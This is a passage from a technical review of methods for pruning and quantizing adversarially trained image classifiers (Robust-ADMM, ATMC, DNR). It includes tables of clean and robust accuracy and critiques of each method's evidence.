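| 2 to 1 | 75% | 64.53 / 37.90 | 64.39 / 38.05 | 57.16 / 34.40 |
| 16 to 2 | 98.4% | 71.80 / 42.86 | 69.47 / 42.14 | 71.16 / 42.45 |
| 8 to 2 | 94% | 73.36 / 43.17 | 72.52 / 43.34 | 71.16 / 42.45 |
| 4 to 2 | 75% | 73.21 / 43.14 | 73.47 / 43.09 | 71.16 / 42.45 |
| 16 to 4 | 94% | 78.85 / 47.19 | 78.59 / 46.17 | 77.35 / 44.99 |
| 8 to 4 | 75% | 78.12 / 45.49 | 78.64 / 45.19 | 77.35 / 44.99 |
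| 16 to 8 | 75% | 81.83 / 48.00 | 80.79 / 46.40 | 77.26 / 47.28 |

When pruning from width 16 to width 1, ADMM beats the simple pipeline by 3.9 points in clean accuracy and 1.8 points in robust accuracy. The pruned network keeps about 77% of the dense network's robust accuracy with 0.4% of its weights.

But ADMM gets almost the same result at width 1 from every starting width. Starting from width 16 gains nothing over starting from width 2, although the dense width-16 network is nearly 7 points more robust than the dense width-2 one. The simple pipeline does worse as the starting network grows, and from width 2 it ties with ADMM. So at this final size, ADMM's advantage is that it still works well when the starting network is unnecessarily large. Someone who needs a width-1 network could adversarially train one of width 2, which takes far less compute, prune it once, and get the same accuracy.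 At a final width of 2, the best results of the two methods are also practically equal.

Ye and colleagues conclude that ADMM helps most when the starting and final sizes are far apart. The results for width 1 fit that conclusion, but those for the other widths are less consistent. Starting from width 16, the advantage in robust accuracy is 1.8 points at width 1, 0.7 at width 2, 1.0 at width 4 and 1.6 at width 8, where the method removes only three quarters of the weights. Across all ten pairs of starting and final widths, the advantage averages 0.7 points in robust accuracy and 1.4 in clean accuracy.

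The paper's way of choosing checkpoints is a weakness when the gaps are this small. Ye and colleagues report each network at the point in training where its average loss on clean and adversarial test images was lowest. Using the test set for this makes every figure somewhat optimistic, and it may not favor all methods equally. Robust accuracy can change a great deal during training. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) picked checkpoints on separate validation images and found that a dense ResNet-18 fell from 51.10% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint to 43.61% at the end. A dense network a tenth of the size lost 1.3 points, still more than most of the gaps between ADMM and the pipeline. The ResNet comparison also has no repeated runs, so differences below about a point are best read as ties.

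A transfer test on MNIST reduces the concern that PGD was too weak to measure the pruned networks' robustness. If PGD had failed because the gradients were useless, adversarial examples made on another network might have fooled the pruned networks more often than their own did. Ye and colleagues tried examples made on three dense networks. For eight of the nine pruned networks, even the most damaging set lowered accuracy less than PGD on the network itself did, and for the ninth it lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points more. AutoAttack did not yet exist, and the independent retest with it came later.

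### Against a method without the dual variable

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues also tested LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They replaced ADMM with proximal gradient descent, which is the same as projected gradient descent when there is a hard limit on nonzero weights. At high pruning rates this method failed, and so did pruning a trained network and retraining it. ADMM gave good results in the same training time.

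Proximal gradient descent's failure is what we would expect from the two-weight example, since early bad choices tend to last without a dual variable. But the appendix gives no accuracies, pruning rates or learning rates for this test, so this is weak evidence of how large the difference is. The simple pipeline also failed outright here, though on the ResNet it was at most 1.8 points less robust than ADMM. Small LeNets tend to collapse under adversarial training even without pruning, and ADMM may have helped mainly by preventing that collapse.

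### Can a small robust network be trained from scratch?

Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim in their abstract that adversarially training a small network from scratch gives neither robustness nor high clean accuracy. If that is true, pruning would be necessary as well as useful.

Results from the smallest networks support the claim. The width-1 LeNet for MNIST, which has about 13,000 weights, nearly all in one layer, collapsed to 11.35% under adversarial training. The width-2 version did no better, and the smallest LeNet for CIFAR-10 also got stuck, at 10%. But when ADMM started from a width-4 MNIST network, it produced a width-1 network with 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy.

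With the ResNets, by contrast, training from scratch works at width 1, but the network has 7.0 points lower clean accuracy and 3.6 points lower robust accuracy than one pruned from width 16 with ADMM. At width 2, those gaps shrink to 0.6 and 0.4, and the simple pipeline from width 16 is slightly worse than training from scratch. ADMM's best width-2 network, pruned from width 8, is only 0.7 points more robust than the one trained from scratch.

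Training on MNIST also did not fail every time. Of the 21 combinations of initialization and optimizer that Ye and colleagues tried, 19 averaged exactly 11.35% accuracy. With Adam and Kaiming-normal initialization, a common way of scaling the random starting weights, one of ten runs succeeded, and the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust accuracy. If the other nine runs scored 11.35%, the successful one must have reached about 94.7% clean and 88.1% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy would then be slightly higher than the 87.79% of the same-size network that ADMM pruned from width 16.

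With Adam and uniform initialization, the averages were 78.86% and 70.47%. For ten runs to average 78.86%, at least eight of them must have avoided getting stuck at 11.35%. Ye and colleagues call the accuracy in these two exceptions much worse than that of their pruned networks, but they compare averages that may include failed runs with results from single pruned networks. A 13,000-weight network can evidently learn a robust classifier from scratch if it has a good initialization.

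Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain why so many runs get stuck. Their simplest example has a single input x = 1, a single weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which ordinary training lowers by making θ more and more negative. An attacker who can shift x by up to ε raises the loss to

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\theta+\epsilon|\theta|)\big)$$

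If ε is 0.6, a negative θ still lowers the loss, because θ + 0.6|θ| is negative. If ε is 1.2, the same expression is positive for any θ other than zero. The best weight is then zero, so the classifier's output doesn't depend on its input. Liu and colleagues prove that setting all weights to zero is also optimal for linear classifiers with several classes when the perturbation limit is above some threshold.

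The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but these normally start with weights near zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they took longer to move away from that region when the limit was larger. When training gets stuck, the usual cause is a dead layer, in which every ReLU unit outputs zero for every training image. The layers before it then receive no gradient, and the layers after it receive the same input every time, so the network gives the same output for every image. Adversarial training favors dead units because no perturbation can change their output, and a narrow layer dies more easily because it has fewer units.

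Their remedy is to start with a perturbation limit of zero and raise it gradually. For a LeNet on MNIST with a final limit of 0.4, this reduced the clean error from 1.56% to 1.08% and the error under PGD from 8.58% to 6.64%. Liu and colleagues argue that small networks need this warm-up too, because there are often good robust solutions that training with a fixed limit fails to find. They cite robust networks obtained by pruning as an example.

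Li and colleagues instead attribute the MNIST collapse to insufficient network capacity. They reproduced it with a small convolutional network at 80% sparsity and found that it disappeared with the much larger VGG-16. This shows that a larger network is easier to train, but not that the small one lacks the necessary capacity.

At more practical sizes, pruning still has a modest advantage on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues adversarially trained dense versions of ResNet-18 with the same number of parameters as their sparse networks. At a tenth of the original size, the small dense network reached 77.13% clean accuracy and 46.81% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. A sparse network with a mask from one-shot magnitude pruning reached 77.99% and 49.31%.

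The advantage can disappear when pruning removes whole filters, which is the closest match to the ResNet comparison above. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) pruned filters from robust networks and then retrained each pruned architecture twice, once from the surviving weights and once from new random weights. At the highest pruning level, 90%, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 reached 74.24% clean and 42.39% robust accuracy from random weights, compared with 69.38% and 41.20% from the surviving weights. Starting from the surviving weights did help when the method removed individual weights.

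The claim that small robust networks need pruning holds for very small networks trained with the standard recipe. For CIFAR-10 networks of moderate size, pruning from a larger network usually adds a few points at most.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis for ordinary training. It holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the large network's accuracy when trained alone from those same starting weights. If adversarial training also has winning tickets, the trained values of the surviving weights matter less than the mask and the starting values.

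Ye and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adversarially training small LeNets whose starting weights were inherited from larger ones. Training failed in six of ten cases, all with a final width of 1 or 2, and they concluded that the hypothesis needs more study in the adversarial setting. The table compares the four successful cases with the other two routes, giving clean and then robust accuracy in percent.

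| Widths | Inherited starting weights | New random weights | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 97.36 / 90.19 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.31 / 93.93 |
| 8 to 4 | 98.64 / 94.66 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.87 / 94.27 |
| 16 to 4 | 98.42 / 91.63 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.87 / 94.77 |
| 16 to 8 | 98.96 / 95.49 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.01 / 95.44 |

Two of the four networks match ADMM, and both are more robust than the larger networks their starting weights came from. One trained without the collapse that occurred with new random weights. The six failures all occurred at widths where LeNets trained from scratch also collapsed, so they probably result from that training problem and provide little evidence about lottery tickets.

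Later experiments on larger networks did find robust tickets. Li and colleagues removed 80% of VGG-16's weights in one step, reset the rest to their starting values and trained them adversarially on CIFAR-10. The sparse network had 45.73% robust accuracy after 60 epochs, compared with 44.78% for the dense network after 100. The sparse network's clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower. They had chosen the mask by training against a one-step attack, which takes little computation, and in a closely related test the network that supplied the mask had only 0.4% robust accuracy under PGD. Chen and colleagues took masks from the first epochs of ordinary training. At 90% sparsity, such a mask led to 49.09% robust accuracy after adversarial training, close to the 49.31% from one-shot pruning, which takes more computation. These results suggest that a good mask at these sparsities doesn't require much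 information about the adversarial loss, which leaves ADMM less room to improve on simpler rules.

Wang, Liao and colleagues found tickets by pruning in several rounds. At 90% sparsity, their VGG-16 ticket had 78.87% clean and 45.15% robust accuracy, slightly better than the dense network's 78.57% and 44.68%. At 95% sparsity, robust accuracy dropped to 40.10%. A ResNet-18 ticket at 90% sparsity had 47.36% robust accuracy, compared with 49.40% for the dense network, but lost more than 12 points of clean accuracy.

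Adversarially trained weights are still worth keeping in some settings. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reports that subnetworks of untrained, random networks can already be somewhat robust, but that subnetworks of adversarially trained networks are more robust, even when the random subnetworks are adversarially fine-tuned. *S2AP* (2025) also reports that tickets drawn from random weights without fine-tuning are less accurate than networks produced by methods that train, prune and fine-tune.

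Wang, Liao and colleagues attribute the negative result of Ye and colleagues to pruning every layer by the same share, which can turn the smallest layers into bottlenecks. They instead ranked weights across the whole network. They compared the two methods using the simple pipeline, removing 90% of VGG-16's weights in one step and then retraining adversarially. Equal shares per layer gave 72.1% clean and 41.98% robust accuracy, while a single ranking across all layers gave 79.83% and 44.36%. For ResNet-18, the clean difference was 3.8 points but the robust difference was only 0.3. Robust-ADMM also prunes every layer by the same share. On VGG-16, doing so lowered the simple pipeline's robust accuracy by 2.38 points, which is more than ADMM gained over that pipeline in any of the ResNet comparisons.

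## ATMC: pruning, factorization and quantization under one adversarial loss

Robust-ADMM prunes every layer by the same share. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead sets one limit for the whole network. Its method, ATMC (adversarially trained model compression), also combines pruning with factorization, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a product of other matrices, and quantization, which restricts the weights to a small set of values so each takes fewer bits to store.

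### Three sparse matrices in each layer

A layer multiplies its input by an m × n matrix W. ATMC replaces that matrix with

$$W=UV+C$$

where U is m × m, and V and C are m × n. If θ stands for all these matrices in all L layers, the full problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)} f^{\text{adv}}(\theta;x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\|U^{(l)}\|_0+\|V^{(l)}\|_0+\|C^{(l)}\|_0\big)\le k,$$

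$$|U^{(l)}|_0,\ |V^{(l)}|_0,\ |C^{(l)}|_0\ \le\ 2^b\ \text{ for every layer } l$$

The double bars count nonzero entries, and the single bars count distinct nonzero values. For example, a matrix with the entries 0, 1, 4 and 1 has three nonzero entries but two distinct nonzero values. With b = 8, each matrix can use up to 256 different values.

ATMC saves space only through zeros in U, V and C, whereas factorization usually saves it by making U narrow and V short. Gui and colleagues take m to be at least n, so the three matrices together have at least three times as many entries as W. The product UV allows reuse: if a column of U has 10 nonzero entries and the matching row of V also has 10, those 20 numbers produce 100 nonzero weights in W. These weights can't vary independently, so C adjusts single weights wherever the pattern fits badly. When U and V are zero, ATMC reduces to ordinary pruning,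 so it can represent every network that ordinary pruning can with the same k.

Ranking the entries by magnitude is less natural here than in ordinary pruning, because which entries are kept depends partly on how training divides the scale between U and V. Multiplying U by 10 and dividing V by 10 leaves the network unchanged, but a magnitude rule would then remove many more entries from V.

### Clustering around a fixed zero

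For each batch of images, ATMC runs PGD and then makes three updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\Pi_k\Big(\theta-\gamma\nabla_\theta\big[f(\theta;x^{\text{adv}},y)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta'+u\|^2\big]\Big)$$

$$\theta'\leftarrow\text{ZeroKmeans}_{2^b}(\theta+u)$$

$$u\leftarrow u+\theta-\theta'$$

The first line takes one gradient step with learning rate γ, then keeps the k largest entries in the whole network and sets the rest to zero. The second makes a quantized copy θ′ of each matrix, and the third adds the remaining gap between the matrix and its copy to the dual variable.

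ZeroKmeans is one-dimensional k-means clustering with an extra center that stays at zero. It picks 2^b nonzero entries at random as the other starting centers and assigns every entry to the nearest center. It then moves each nonzero center to the average of its entries, and repeats the assignment and averaging until nothing changes.

*A Unified Framework of DNN Weight Pruning and Weight Clustering/Quantization Using ADMM* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect on a small matrix. Pruning has set seven of the 16 entries to zero, and 2 bits allow four different nonzero values for the other nine. The two middle columns of the table are from that paper, and the last applies ZeroKmeans, starting from the centers in the third column.

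| Weight | Evenly spaced values | Clustering the nonzero weights | ZeroKmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.01 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Total squared error | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

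In the first round, −0.02 and 0.17 join the zero center because it is closer to them than the centers at −0.26 and 0.37. The center at −0.26 then has only −0.49 left and moves there, while the center at 0.37 moves to 0.47, the average of 0.38 and 0.56. The next round changes nothing.

If the zero center could move, it would go to the average of −0.02, 0.17 and the seven zeros, which is about 0.017. All seven pruned weights would become nonzero again.

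If the randomly chosen starting centers are all positive, zero is the closest value to every negative weight, and those weights stay at zero in every later round. This practically never happens with 256 centers, but less extreme versions can, so the clustering only approximates the nearest quantized matrix.

The dual variable u can reverse some of these choices. The weight 0.17 has a copy at 0, which adds 0.17 to u. If the weight doesn't change, the next clustering uses 0.34, which is closer to 0.47 than to 0.

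### What is left for ADMM to do

In Robust-ADMM the copy is sparse, so the dual variable accumulates the gap between θ and the copy, which favors restoring a weight that the projection should not have removed. ATMC instead quantizes the copy and imposes sparsity directly on θ after every gradient step. When a weight is removed, both θ and the copy are normally zero there, so the gap is zero and the dual variable accumulates nothing that would help restore the weight. The weight returns only if one gradient step makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight, as in plain projected gradient descent. ADMM therefore has almost no influence on which weights ATMC prunes.

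With 32 bits, ADMM drops out altogether. The limit is then about 4.3 billion distinct values per matrix, while the largest network that Gui and colleagues list for their main experiments has 21 million weights. The clustering can return its input unchanged. The algorithm starts with θ′ = θ and u = 0, so the pull ρ(θ − θ′ + u) is zero in the first gradient step. After that step,

$$\theta'=\theta+u=\theta,\qquad u\leftarrow 0+\theta-\theta'=0$$

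and the same holds in every later round. What remains is

$$\theta\leftarrow\Pi_k\big(\theta-\gamma\nabla_\theta f^{\text{adv}}(\theta)\big)$$

ATMC with 32 bits (ATMC-32) is projected gradient descent on U, V and C, whatever the value of ρ.

The example commands that Gui and colleagues published with their code agree with this. They train a CIFAR-10 network in four stages:

1. Adversarially train the dense network for 200 epochs.
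2. Train for 200 more epochs with a projection that keeps 0.5% of the weights.
3. Run ATMC-32 for 200 epochs from that sparse network, with the same projection and no quantizer selected.
4. Run ATMC-8, the 8-bit version, for 150 epochs from the result, with k-means around a fixed zero.

Only the last stage has a quantized copy that differs from the weights. So although the formulation is a single problem, the published recipe solves it in stages, and training an 8-bit network takes 750 epochs in total.

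ADMM played a larger role in the earlier work that ATMC builds on. *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part II* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Idelbayev, 2017) treated quantization as a constrained problem in which training also learns the allowed values. *Efficient Micro-Structured Weight Unification and Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2021) notes that other researchers used ADMM to train networks with only two or three possible weight values.

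The 2018 framework of Ye and colleagues then gave pruning and quantization a copy and a dual variable each:

$$\min_\theta\ f(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|^2+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-y+v\|^2$$

Here z is sparse and y is quantized. They found the full version too complex, so in practice they pruned first and then quantized the surviving weights. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ADMM-NN*, used the same order, reasoning that networks usually have more surplus weights than surplus bits, since removing one bit doubles the rounding error. On AlexNet, pruning took 72 hours and quantization 24, and together they reduced weight storage 231-fold with no loss of clean accuracy. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Progressive DNN Compression*, split both operations into several smaller steps to compress further.

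None of these methods trained on adversarial examples. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Quantization* later proved that a variant of ADMM converges to certain stationary points, and described this as the first analysis of an ADMM-type method with discrete constraints.

### Separating the gains

Gui and colleagues built most of their baselines themselves because no existing method had the same aim. Two of them help isolate the effects of ATMC's parts. The first, AP, is the prune-then-fine-tune pipeline. The second, projected ℓ0 pruning (Aℓ0), starts from the same dense robust network and runs projected gradient descent on W itself, with an adversarial loss and a limit on the number of nonzero weights.

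Most of the published results use a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and appear only as graphs. An appendix gives exact figures at 8/255 for a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under seven steps of PGD, both in percent. The share kept is the number of nonzero entries in all matrices divided by the number of weights in the original network, so 0.005 means about 106,000 nonzero entries and 0.001 about 21,000.

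| Share kept | Prune, then fine-tune (AP) | Projected ℓ0 pruning (Aℓ0) | ATMC-32 | ATMC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 72.96 / 45.69 | 75.63 / 48.13 | 75.69 / 48.75 | 74.86 / 48.10 |
| 0.003 | 69.05 / 42.47 | 71.69 / 45.59 | 72.19 / 46.45 | 71.68 / 44.86 |
| 0.001 | 55.10 / 33.98 | 55.64 / 35.32 | 56.78 / 36.08 | 55.88 / 35.29 |

Letting the mask change during adversarial training, the step from AP to Aℓ0, adds 2.4, 3.1 and 1.3 points of robust accuracy at the three sizes. Factorization, the step from Aℓ0 to ATMC-32, adds another 0.6 to 0.9 points. Restricting each matrix to 256 values then lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points. ATMC-8 is therefore level with Aℓ0 at two of the sizes and slightly behind at the third, but uses 8 bits per number instead of 32.

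So most of ATMC's lead over the simple pipeline comes from projected gradient descent, which has no dual variable. This is surprising because a method of this kind failed on a small LeNet in Robust-ADMM's appendix and never left a bad choice in the two-weight example. One likely reason for the difference is that the smallest surviving weight in the two-weight example was large. Among tens of thousands of surviving weights, some are nearly always close to zero, and a removed weight needs only a small gradient step to overtake one of them. Gui and colleagues describe Robust-ADMM as concurrent work and did not test it, so their results can't show whether ADMM would have chosen a better mask than Aℓ0 did.

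Part of the gain over AP may also come from how many weights each layer keeps. Aℓ0 ranks weights across the whole network, but it is unclear from the description of AP whether AP does the same or ranks them within each layer.

The gain from joint optimization also depends on the sparsity. Gui and colleagues repeated the comparison with WRM, a different form of adversarial training that penalizes large perturbations instead of forbidding them. At 90% to 95% sparsity, pruning once and fine-tuning (AP) did just as well as joint optimization (Aℓ0). With 10% of the weights kept, robust accuracy under WRM's own attack was 82.71% for AP and 82.50% for Aℓ0. With 5% kept, it was 81.90% and 81.75%. Aℓ0 led only with 0.1% kept, by 72.62% to 69.52%.

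Factorization seems to help more in a larger network. The next table is for a ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

| Share kept | AP | Aℓ0 | ATMC-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 85.43 / 59.64 | 86.21 / 61.24 | 87.96 / 62.19 |
| 0.001 | 62.32 / 38.59 | 67.50 / 42.63 | 73.45 / 44.77 |
| 0.0008 | 55.99 / 32.54 | 64.24 / 40.24 | 71.10 / 43.47 |

At the smallest size, ATMC-32 beats Aℓ0 by 3.2 points in robust accuracy and 6.9 points in clean accuracy. It beats AP by 10.9 and 15.1 points respectively, the largest margins in the paper's tables.

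Some of ATMC-32's lead over Aℓ0 may come from extra training rather than factorization. In the published commands, ATMC-32 starts from a network that has already been through projected ℓ0 pruning and trains it for another 200 epochs. It is unclear whether the tables come from the same sequence, because the paper gives 150 epochs for ATMC on CIFAR-10, and the authors told reviewers that ATMC's training time was comparable to that of AP and Aℓ0.

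The other reason is a discrepancy in the ResNet101 figures. The authors' reply to the reviewers lists six figures for ATMC-32 that are identical to those in the Aℓ0 column above, but the published ATMC-32 figures are higher. The reply may have had the wrong label, or the authors may have trained ATMC further before publication. In either case, the AP column did not change.

To test joint quantization, Gui and colleagues compared ATMC-8 with an ATMC-32 network rounded to 8 bits on an evenly spaced grid after training. They used a WideResNet (a residual network with wider layers) on SVHN at 4/255. With 1% kept, robust accuracy was 69.54% for ATMC-8 and 68.55% for the rounded network. With 0.1% kept, it was 40.28% and 35.33%, and the gap in clean accuracy was also about 5 points.

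This comparison changes two things, because ATMC-8 quantizes during training and learns its values instead of spacing them evenly. At 0.1%, the learned values could account for much of the difference. The SVHN network then has about 11,000 nonzero entries. A WideResNet of this size has around 16 layers and 48 matrices, so each matrix has about 230 nonzero entries if they are spread evenly. Since 8 bits allow 256 values, clustering after training could reproduce nearly every weight in an average matrix exactly. Clustering the finished ATMC-32 network would have separated the two effects.

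### What the reviewers asked

One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer was not convinced that joint optimization was much better than adversarial training followed by compression, since the curves in one of the paper's figures nearly coincided. The authors replied that AP was their best two-step baseline and that ATMC consistently beat it. They added that Aℓ0 optimizes the same adversarial loss end to end, so any lead of ATMC-32 over Aℓ0 comes only from the new parameterization of the weights. This agrees with the derivation above, and it means that the case for joint optimization depends on how Aℓ0 compares with AP.

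Another reviewer asked why the attack limit was 4/255, whether the networks could withstand 20 or more attack steps, and whether PGD had started from random points. The authors confirmed the random starts and added results at 8/255. Against 40 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, they reported robust accuracies of 64.35%, 62.44% and 51.72% for ATMC-32 with 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of the weights kept. They wrote that ATMC-32 still beat the baselines but gave no baseline figures for the longer attack.

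The standard test is rather weak. At a limit of 8, its seven steps each move a pixel value by 10/7 levels, for a total of 10. The allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts near one end can't reach the other. Mądry and colleagues' seven training steps covered 14 levels. ATMC-32 also stayed ahead of AP when Gui and colleagues varied the PGD limit and when they tried WRM and a one-step attack. But all of these attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so none would reveal a network whose gradients mislead the attacker.

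Gui and colleagues also noticed that the gap between clean and robust accuracy is smaller in compressed networks, and suggested that compression may act as a useful regularizer. At 8/255, however, ATMC-32's gap shrinks from 26.9 to 20.7 points as the fraction kept drops from 0.5% to 0.1% only because clean accuracy falls by 19 points and robust accuracy by 13.

### Smaller files, but not always faster networks

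ATMC's model size is the number of nonzero entries times the bits per entry, plus storage for the learned values. Excluding that storage, the CIFAR-10 ResNet34 shrinks from 85 megabytes to 425 kilobytes when 0.5% of its entries are kept, and to 106 kilobytes when those entries are also stored in 8 bits each.

The count leaves out the position of each nonzero entry, which a real file must store. If 0.5% of the entries are nonzero and scattered at random, even an ideal code needs about 9 bits to locate each one, more than the 8 bits for its value. ATMC needs nearly 11 because its three matrices spread the nonzero entries over at least three times as many positions. With positions included, going from 32-bit to 8-bit values cuts the file to about 44% of its 32-bit size, rather than 25%.

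The learned values take space too. ResNet34 has 34 main layers and so 102 matrices. If each matrix stores 256 values at 32 bits, that adds 104 kilobytes, about as much as the 8-bit entries themselves. With 0.1% kept, each matrix has only about 208 nonzero entries on average. If most of them have distinct values, listing those values takes as much space as storing the entries at 32 bits, so quantization saves nothing.

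Other papers also leave out the overhead of storing weight positions. Yang, Gui and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this overhead in *Automatic Neural Network Compression by Sparsity-Quantization Joint Learning* but exclude it because different indexing schemes would make comparisons unfair.

Setting scattered weights to zero does not necessarily make a network faster. The chip has to look up where each remaining weight belongs, which also makes it harder to do many multiplications in parallel. Ren and colleagues note that cutting the number of weights in AlexNet's convolutional layers by a factor of 2.7 often made the network slower on real hardware. They define a break-even ratio for each layer, which is the least pruning at which the layer runs no slower than before. This ratio differs from chip to chip.

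Using 8-bit weights doesn't guarantee a faster network either. Fast 8-bit arithmetic relies on evenly spaced values, which a chip can treat as whole numbers with one common scale. ATMC's 8-bit codes point to arbitrary learned values, so the chip must look up each value before multiplying. Gui and colleagues aimed only to reduce the network's size, and suggest removing whole groups of weights for speed.

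### Later work on pruning and quantization

Yang and colleagues, who include three of ATMC's authors, used the same split a year later without an adversarial loss. The weights are sparse, the copy is quantized, and ADMM pulls them together. Their limit applies to the total number of bits:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} b(W^{(l)})\,\|W^{(l)}\|_0\le S_{\text{budget}}$$

Here b is the number of bits per weight in layer l. Pruning a weight saves more storage in a layer with many bits, so the projection ranks weights by their squared size divided by their bits. A second projection redistributes the bits between layers. On CIFAR-10, this shrank the weight data of a ResNet-50 by a factor of 836 with no loss of clean accuracy, keeping 2.2% of the weights at an average of 1.8 bits. ATMC uses the same bit width in every layer, and nobody appears to have combined the flexible budget with adversarial training.

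Recent work on combining pruning and quantization also mostly concerns clean accuracy. Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Joint Structured Pruning and Quantization for Efficient Neural Network Training and Compression*, use a partly projected gradient method that guarantees each layer stays within its bit limit. *Prune-Then-Quantize or Quantize-Then-Prune* studies whether the order of the two operations matters. Most earlier papers had assumed it did not.

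Studies of robust networks tend to examine pruning and quantization separately. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) tested some networks pruned to 80% sparsity and others with 8-bit weights. On Fashion-MNIST, three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning made normally trained compressed networks about as robust as adversarially trained ones. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) pruned small adversarially trained MNIST networks and simulated hardware faults that set weights to zero, but did not quantize the networks.

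The closest recent counterpart to ATMC is CACTUS, from *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025). It aims for certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verification program can prove that no perturbation within the limit changes a correct answer. CACTUS trains without ADMM, averaging the loss over the full network and compressed versions of it and recomputing the pruning masks for every batch. Because rounding has no useful gradient, it handles quantization by training against the worst small shift of the weights.

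The table gives clean and then certified accuracy for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Trained for | Uncompressed | 70% sparsity | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 51.97 / 34.76 | 51.94 / 32.46 | 38.16 / 21.64 |
| Quantization | 51.27 / 32.65 | 45.62 / 27.94 | 49.16 / 28.81 |
| Both | 50.11 / 31.87 | 48.63 / 31.20 | 42.62 / 27.51 |

The network trained for both pruning and quantization has about one point lower certified accuracy under each than a network trained for that kind of compression alone, but with 8-bit weights its clean accuracy is 6.5 points lower. Xu and Singh report no results for a network that is both pruned and quantized, and 70% sparsity leaves 60 times as many weights as ATMC kept at 99.5%.

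## DNR: a sparse robust network trained in a single run

*A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020) introduces dynamic network rewiring (DNR), which sets roughly 95% of a network's random starting weights to zero and keeps the network that sparse through one run of adversarial training. Robust-ADMM and ATMC instead start from a dense network that has already been adversarially trained.

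The DNR paper criticizes ADMM for its uncertain convergence and separate final pruning step. It also objects that ADMM needs a pruning ratio for each layer in advance, and that finding good ratios can take several runs. DNR needs only one target, the sparsity of the whole network.

### Removing and regrowing weights

DNR takes its pruning rule from sparse momentum, which Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019) developed for ordinary training in *Sparse Networks from Scratch*. Momentum is a running average of the gradient:

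$$M^{t+1}=\alpha M^{t}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

With α = 0.9, the average mostly covers the last ten or so batches. Zero weights also have momentum, which estimates how fast the loss would fall if they were restored. After each epoch, the method removes a share p of the nonzero weights in every layer, starting with the smallest. It then divides the freed places among the layers in proportion to the average momentum of their nonzero weights. Within each layer, it restores the zero weights with the largest momentum.

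Suppose two layers have 100 nonzero weights each and p is 50%. The method removes 50 from each. If the average momentum in the second layer is three times that in the first, the second layer gets 75 of the 100 free places and the first gets 25. The first layer now has 75 nonzero weights and the second has 125, so the total is still 200.

A three-weight example shows how regrowth corrects a bad choice of mask. Take the loss ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₂ − 2)² + ½(θ₃ − 1)², allow two nonzero weights and replace one per round. If the first mask allows only θ₂ and θ₃, training reaches (0, 2, 1). The rule then removes θ₃ and regrows θ₁, which has the largest gradient, and training reaches (3, 2, 0), the best solution with two nonzero weights. Projected gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would have stayed at (0, 2, 1), as it did in the two-weight example. DNR avoids this because a regrown weight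 trains for a whole epoch before its size is compared with the others.

But the rule has to replace a weight every round. It keeps the most useful weight, so in the next round it swaps θ₂ for θ₃, then swaps them back, and so on. DNR limits this swapping by lowering p steadily from 50% to zero during training.

### What remains of ADMM

To this rule Kundu and colleagues add a loss with three parts:

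$$J=\beta\Big[L(\theta\odot m,x,y)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l\|\theta_l\odot m_l-z_l\|^2\Big]+(1-\beta)\,L(\theta\odot m,x+\delta,y)$$

Here m is the mask, z is a copy of the masked weights, l indexes the layers, and δ is the perturbation, which PGD generates. DNR sets β to 0.5, which gives clean and perturbed images equal weight. Robust-ADMM trains only on perturbed images.

DNR keeps the quadratic penalty and the sparse copy from ADMM but drops the dual variable. It resets z to θ ⊙ m at the start of every epoch, which closes the gap between them, and Kundu and colleagues note that the dual variable is therefore always zero.

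In ADMM, the penalty draws unwanted weights towards zero because the copy has zeros where the trained weights do not. In DNR, the weights and the copy have the same zeros, so the penalty only holds each surviving weight near its value at the start of the epoch. DNR uses momentum instead of the dual variable to bring removed weights back. Both contain information about the gradient at a removed weight, but in momentum that information fades within a few dozen batches.

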